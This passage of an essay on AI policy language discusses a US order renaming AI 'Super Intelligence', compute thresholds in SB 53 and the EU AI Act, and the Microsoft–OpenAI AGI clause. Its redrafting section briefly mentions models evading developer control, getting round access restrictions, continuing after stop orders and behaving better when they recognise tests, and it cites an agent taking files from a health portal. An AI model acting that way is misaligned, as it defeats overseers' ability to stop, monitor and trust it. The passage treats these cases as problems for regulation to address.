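These are fair reasons to rename AI, but weaker reasons to call it "super intelligence". The order's argument is about "frontier systems", but its definition covers every system in section 9401(3), including spam filters. The name therefore extends praise for the best systems to all of them, much as Stevenson's persuasive definitions do. The comparison with smartphones also leaves out the main problem, which is that "super intelligence", unlike "smartphone", already referred to a different technology that some people wanted to ban.

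The order cites no consultation except a poll on Truth Social, Trump's social network. "Super intelligence" got 65% of more than 50,000 votes, but the alternative was "superior intelligence", so people who preferred "artificial intelligence" could not vote for it. The signatures of six technology executives, including Google's Sundar Pichai and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, also appear on the document Trump posted.

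Trump said on 4 December that the new term was "much more accurate". Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, had reported that some experts thought it more aspirational than accurate. Much of this disagreement may disappear if both sides state their views without using the term. The experts are presumably saying that today's systems don't greatly exceed people at nearly everything. Trump could accept that and still think the systems are too impressive to be called artificial. The remaining dispute is about which name the government should use, and further tests of the systems won't settle it.

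### Who uses it

Agencies changed their wording quickly where a manager could order it. By 20 October the State Department had sent its staff a cable extending the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*. The cable exempted legal language and historical records. NIH issued its notice three days later, directing questions to its Office of the Chief Super Intelligence Officer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, said it was also updating its communications.

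In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, that would include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In Clayton's title, "intelligence" means information gathered by spies and satellites, so a reader who didn't know the government had renamed AI could mistake the force for an elite espionage unit.

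The old name has remained in use. When the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) announcing the change, the menu on the same page still included "Lead the World in AI" and a link to AI.gov. On 8 October, Trump posted that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026) relays an Axios report that the White House was still using the term.

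Two months later, Giella (2026) judged in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that officials had mostly complied, but both terms were appearing on government websites. On its page about Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, the State Department calls the initiative a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. Updating the name of one of them, AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS), would also change its acronym.

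The Pentagon also had the old term in the name of its main office for this work, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The department's January 2026 AI strategy can keep its title because the order doesn't apply to documents already issued. Anyone searching the department's papers will need to use both terms for years. A researcher who counts mentions of "AI" in federal documents will also see a drop after September 2026 that doesn't reflect how much the government uses or discusses the technology.

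People outside the executive branch could refuse to use the new name. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order the next day telling state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". On 1 December Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed that from next year Congress would not use "SI" for AI. He made an exception for frontier models that have met, or nearly met, what he called "the high bar of super intelligence".

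Giella notes that the industry usually writes "superintelligence", while Trump writes "Super Intelligence". This would help readers tell the two senses apart if people followed it consistently, though it wouldn't help in speech. But Lieu used two words for the older sense, and *Newsweek*'s headline used one word for Trump's term.

Companies have largely kept the older sense as well. Executives' signatures appear with the order, including those of Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Two months later, Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was coming soon, so he was probably not using the word for the systems the government says it already has on its computers.

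### A ban on superintelligence, read twice

In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The scope of the ban would depend on what "superintelligence" means.

| System | Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Super Intelligence (the order) |
|---|---|---|
| A spam filter that learned from old emails | No | Yes |
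| GPT-6 Astra, which is brilliant at mathematics and uneven at office work | No, on the evidence so far | Yes |
| A machine that far outperforms people at nearly everything | Yes | Yes |
| A simple thermostat | No | Probably not, since it builds no model |
| A person with a vastly enhanced brain | Yes | No |

Neither sense contains the other, since Bostrom's includes intellects that aren't machines and the order's includes ordinary software. This second difference matters for Sanders's ban, which would leave existing products alone and stop companies from building something far beyond them if it used Bostrom's sense, but would outlaw spam filters, fraud detection at banks and the software that recommends films if it used the order's.

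Sanders plainly uses "superintelligence" in the older sense, since asking separately for a pause on advanced AI would be pointless if the ban already covered all AI. A court would probably interpret a law worded this way in the same sense. It would look first for a definition in the law, then at the context and the word's ordinary meaning. An executive order about agency paperwork can't change what Congress meant. The risk of a court applying the ban to all AI would be greater if Congress first put the order's definition into the US Code and then passed a ban that left the term undefined.

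The ambiguity could do more harm in a debate. Imagine a television interview in which somebody argues:

- The government uses super intelligence to catch junk mail and detect fraud.
- The senator wants to ban super intelligence.
- Therefore the senator wants to ban the software that catches junk mail and detects fraud.

If the phrase has the order's meaning in the first premise and Bostrom's in the second, both premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. If it has the order's meaning throughout, the second premise is false. Before September 2026, the speaker would have had to say "artificial intelligence" in the first premise and "superintelligence" in the second, and many viewers would have noticed the change.

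The same mistake can reassure people. An agency might report that its SI systems have run for years without a serious accident, and a legislator might take this as evidence that superintelligence is safe. I. J. Good worried about keeping control of a machine more capable than its makers, and a good record with fraud detection is little evidence about whether people could do that.

There is no sign so far that the ambiguity has harmed policy by changing a vote or a ruling. Smaller mistakes are more likely. Suppose a federal agency asks a contractor whether it uses SI to process citizens' data. The contractor uses a program to predict which benefit claims are fraudulent, but the employee who fills in the form knows only the older sense of superintelligence and answers no. The employee would probably have answered correctly if the form had asked about AI. Dickey advises companies to prepare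 for two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings and not in others. NIH's notice prints the definition next to the new term, and doing the same on the agency's form would have helped the employee.

### How far a decree reaches

Trump has changed a lot of official language. He controls job titles, letterheads and web pages, and staff who ignore him can lose their jobs. Cappelen doubts that anyone controls what words mean, but even he could accept that a president can decide which words a department prints.

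Governments have renamed things before. In 2003 the French government told its ministries to write *courriel* instead of "e-mail". The word became normal in official French, while many people went on saying *mail* at home and at work. Because *courriel* was a new word, it couldn't be mistaken for anything else. Gulf of America, Trump's name for the Gulf of Mexico, is also unambiguous. People may refuse to use it, but those who know the name know which body of water it means. "Super Intelligence" is harder to manage because the AI industry still uses the term in another sense.

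Federal money may spread the new term further than orders can. Wiley expects the term to appear in solicitations and procurement documents, and universities that want federal grants have good reason to copy the awarding agency's wording. Researchers dropped "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s when it became a liability with funders, and they could drop it again. But a scientist who writes "SI" in a grant application and "AI" in the resulting paper is using "SI" to suit the funder, which tells us little about what the term means to other scientists.

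In October Trump pledged to remove "artificial intelligence" from relevant documents. EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban 'AI' Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) notes that he left open whether this would extend beyond the federal government. Forbidding private citizens to use the phrase would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. Any later president can also revoke the order. A definition enacted by Congress would last longer, so Kratsios's draft matters more than the order.

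The term also keeps its older associations despite the decree, perhaps even for Trump. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said on 4 December, adding that "we have to be a little bit careful with that." He may have been joking, but the remark resembles a worry people have had since 1965, that a machine might be too intelligent to control, which doesn't apply to ordinary AI such as spam filters.

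## Writing definitions into laws, contracts and shared glossaries

An *operative definition* is a definition in a law, contract or policy that triggers duties or rights when something meets it, whereas a dictionary entry only has to help people understand a word. If Congress enacts a definition of Super Intelligence, for example, companies will have to work out whether their products meet it.

Suppose a fire code requires sprinklers in "tall buildings". An architect needs to know before construction starts whether the requirement applies, so the drafter writes "over 18 metres". Some builders will then put up buildings of 17.9 metres, or argue that the top floor is really a roof terrace, so the code also has to specify how to measure height. And if the drafter chose 18 metres because fire engines' ladders reached that far, the threshold will be outdated once the city buys longer ladders. The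 definition has to sort cases predictably, resist gaming and survive technical change, and doing all three at once is hard.

California has written similar tests into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the California Department of Technology to review the act's main definitions every year. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will cover it, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

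### Two computing thresholds

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both set thresholds for the number of operations, or basic steps of arithmetic, used to train a model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European threshold is 10²⁵, ten times lower, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and so belongs to the class with systemic risk, but the provider can argue that its model is an exception.

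Take a language model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and 21 trillion tokens of training text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 5 × 10²⁵

That is five times the European threshold and half the Californian one. A company that sells the model in both places must assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act, but the model isn't a "frontier model" under SB 53. The company can work this out before it buys any computing time, which is the great advantage of a compute threshold. But it can also truthfully tell Californian officials that it has never trained a "frontier model" while advertising the model as being at the frontier.

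Whether a model meets the threshold can change after release. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so if the company spends another 6 × 10²⁵ operations on those, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model exceeds California's threshold. The AI Act's preamble, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so two lawyers could calculate different totals for the same project.

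One way cheaper training weakens both thresholds is by lowering the cost of each operation. Companies can then afford more operations, and more models cross a fixed threshold. Mondaq cites a projection of around 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Many of those will be unremarkable by then, though SB 53 was meant for the most advanced systems.

If better training methods need fewer operations, powerful models can stay below the legal thresholds. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a company could match our 5 × 10²⁵ model with less than 10²⁵ operations in a little over three years, and the European presumption would no longer apply. A model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁶, California's threshold, in 16 months. LexisNexis'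 *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) identifies distillation as another problem, since a distilled model can be more capable than its own operation count suggests.

The two laws also differ in who can change their thresholds. The European Commission can amend its threshold itself. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power in response to opponents, according to a committee analysis reproduced by California Compute (2025). The Department of Technology now only makes recommendations, the first due on 1 January 2027, and the Legislature must pass any change. This gives companies more warning, but a threshold that loses half its reach in 16 months may need amending often.

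### Abilities, lists and panels

The AI Act uses a training-compute threshold as a shortcut for testing a model's capabilities. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition doesn't go out of date, because the standard rises as the best models improve. But nobody can apply it before a model is trained, and a company that wants its model to fall outside the definition has a reason to test it poorly.

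The Commission can also add a model to the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, even if the model is below the 10²⁵ threshold. It must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date. Customers can check the list without knowing anything about computing, but it won't yet include a model that has just been released.

| Design | Real text | Main strength | Main weakness |
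|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | SB 53: more than 10²⁶ operations | A company can apply it before training | It misses capable models trained efficiently |
| Ability threshold | AI Act: "high impact capabilities" | It measures what officials care about | The answer comes late and depends on the tester's effort |
| Regulator's list | AI Act: published list of models with systemic risk | Anyone can look it up | It lags behind new releases |
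| Expert panel | Microsoft and OpenAI's 2025 agreement | Experts can weigh evidence nobody foresaw | Its decisions are hard to predict |

### The clause that depended on AGI

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Their contract became public in 2026 as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter. If OpenAI's board decided that the company had built AGI, OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology. This provision was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from being controlled by a single profit-driven company.

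The contract's definition describes an ambition fairly well, but it doesn't specify what counts as "economically valuable work" or how to measure performance at it. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations at the time because people in the industry thought AGI was a fantasy.

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the companies added a test for "Sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board found that its AI could generate the maximum profits OpenAI's investors were entitled to, which for Microsoft was then $92 billion. Software developer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) quotes a report that put the total for early investors at about $100 billion. Microsoft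 had to approve the method of calculation.

The $100 billion test for AGI was based on what the AI *could* earn, so applying it would have required a forecast, not just an accountant's check of past earnings. OpenAI could in principle have passed the test while losing money. Some reports missed this distinction. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* described the test as requiring OpenAI to actually generate $100 billion, and concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever".

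By 2025 AGI no longer seemed a fantasy, and OpenAI and Microsoft were arguing about the clause. Altman suggested that AGI was within sight. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called this hype and said the real test would be world economic growth of 10% a year. Both may have been sincere, but each favoured the standard that suited his company, since OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Microsoft wanted the clause removed and was withholding its approval for a restructuring that OpenAI needed.

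In October Microsoft (2025) announced a compromise. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Microsoft therefore had less to lose from a declaration than before.

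The panel was a sensible check on OpenAI, which had a reason to declare too early. It couldn't help if OpenAI declared too late, because it had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared. The announcement also didn't explain how the companies would choose the experts or what standard the experts would apply, so the companies could have ended up repeating much of the old argument when choosing members.

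That never happened. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and process were unchanged, but in April Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. GeekWire relays a report that the cap is $38 billion. At the 20% share given in *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of revenue. Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied, and Brockman later confirmed this. The companies replaced a disputed term with a date and a sum of money, which either of them can check.

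Nobody ever applied the clause, so its history can't show that an interested party would have judged dishonestly. But a vague trigger can matter even if it is never used, since Microsoft had to bargain over a declaration that OpenAI might make. The argument for letting OpenAI's board decide is that it knew more about the technology than any outsider. That is a reason for the company to supply the evidence, but not for it to make the decision as well.

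SB 53 creates a similar problem in the opposite direction, because large developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and benefit from finding that their models fall below them. The law requires them to publish their approach, justify any material change within 30 days and report how far outside evaluators were involved. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer can still choose a lenient threshold, but it will have trouble hiding the choice.

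### Shared glossaries

Drafters can also borrow a definition from a shared glossary. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard from 2022, defines basic AI terms for other standards to build on. ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI, uses its vocabulary. The US standards agency NIST adapted its 2023 definition of an AI system partly from ISO/IEC 22989 and partly from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. NIST's glossary of "trustworthy AI" often gives several definitions of one term. This helps drafters trace the term's different meanings, but they still have to choose among them.

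The glossary of the 2025 International AI Safety Report describes alignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions or values, which may be those of developers, users or society as a whole, depending on the context. This accurately reflects how people use the word, but a contract that copied it would leave unclear whose intentions or values count. Anyone who borrows from the report should also name the edition, since its wording on "loss of control" has changed.

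Some evidence suggests that lawmakers follow shared definitions. SB 53 describes AI as "an engineered or machine-based system", which is NIST's phrase, and the rest of the sentence closely follows the OECD's 2023 wording. However, SB 53 uses this language to define an AI *model*, whereas NIST and the OECD were defining an AI *system*. The AI Act distinguishes the two, because a model needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The mismatch probably does little harm in SB 53, where the duties depend on the narrower term "frontier model", but a company that assumes the two definitions cover the same thing could make a mistake.

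There seems to be no study of whether people who cite a glossary go on to use its terms as defined. A researcher could start by collecting documents that cite ISO/IEC 22989 and checking each later use of its terms against the standard's definitions.

### Redrafting a clause

Suppose a bill says, "Developers shall keep highly capable models aligned and under control." Most people would agree with it, but a developer can't tell which models it covers or what would breach it.

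SB 53, though carefully drafted, uses "control" in three ways and defines none of them. The word refers to the ownership of companies (an affiliate may be under "common control"), to a developer's power over its model (a model may be "evading the control" of its developer), and to safeguards ("controls"). Yet a developer has a legal duty to report a "loss of control" that causes death or injury, and must do so within 15 days of discovering it. Requiring an injury makes the duty easier to apply, but it also means that the incident in which an OpenAI agent took files from an Australian health portal would not have been reportable on this ground, since nobody seems to have been hurt.

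To redraft the sentence, we can ask of each phrase which sense it has, what evidence would show a breach, and who would look for it. The result might be:

1. This law covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, counting all later training and the generation of synthetic data. It also covers any model on the regulator's public list. The regulator may list a model that scores above a pass mark announced in advance, after giving 30 days' notice.
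2. Before release, the developer must publish rules for the model's behaviour. The rules must specify whose instructions take priority and which breaches are serious.
3. Before release, an evaluator chosen by the regulator must give the model 3,000 tasks that offer an opportunity for a serious breach. The developer may release the model only if it commits none.
4. The developer must be able to stop every copy it runs within 15 minutes of an order from a named officer, and must demonstrate this to the evaluator in an unannounced drill every three months.
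5. The developer must log what the model does on other organisations' computers and review the logs weekly. It must report any case in which the model got round an access restriction, or carried on after an order to stop, within 15 days of discovering it and whether or not anyone was hurt.

The numbers are only illustrations, but somebody can check each one. A model that commits a serious breach once in every thousand such tasks has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 without one (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), if the tasks are independent and resemble real use. Some tasks should look like ordinary work, in case the model behaves better when it recognises a test. The regulator chooses the evaluator because the developer gains from a pass. Without the weekly review, a developer could delay a deadline that runs from discovery by not looking for problems.

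The redraft gives up some of what the original sentence covered:

| Original words | What the redraft checks | What it no longer covers |
|---|---|---|
| "highly capable" | Operations used in training, or a place on the list | A powerful model trained cheaply, until the regulator lists it |
| "aligned" | Serious breaches of published rules during tests | What the model is trying to do, and harms that no rule mentions |
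| "under control" | Stopping the developer's own copies, and reporting incidents | Stolen or downloaded copies, and staff who approve whatever the model recommends |

The loss is greatest for "aligned". A developer could publish rules that let its model deceive customers on a company's behalf, and a model that followed them perfectly would pass. The original sentence would have forbidden this if "aligned" meant acting on society's values, but a developer who took it to mean obeying the operator would have seen no problem.

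Adding a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm could recover some of the loss. Courts already apply that standard to drivers and doctors without a complete list of what it requires. But developers may learn what it requires only when somebody sues. SB 53's opening findings say that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but they impose no duty. The redrafted bill could give the general duty legal force and reserve automatic fines for breaches of the five numbered paragraphs. The developer whose rules permit deception would then avoid the automatic fines but might have to defend those rules in court.
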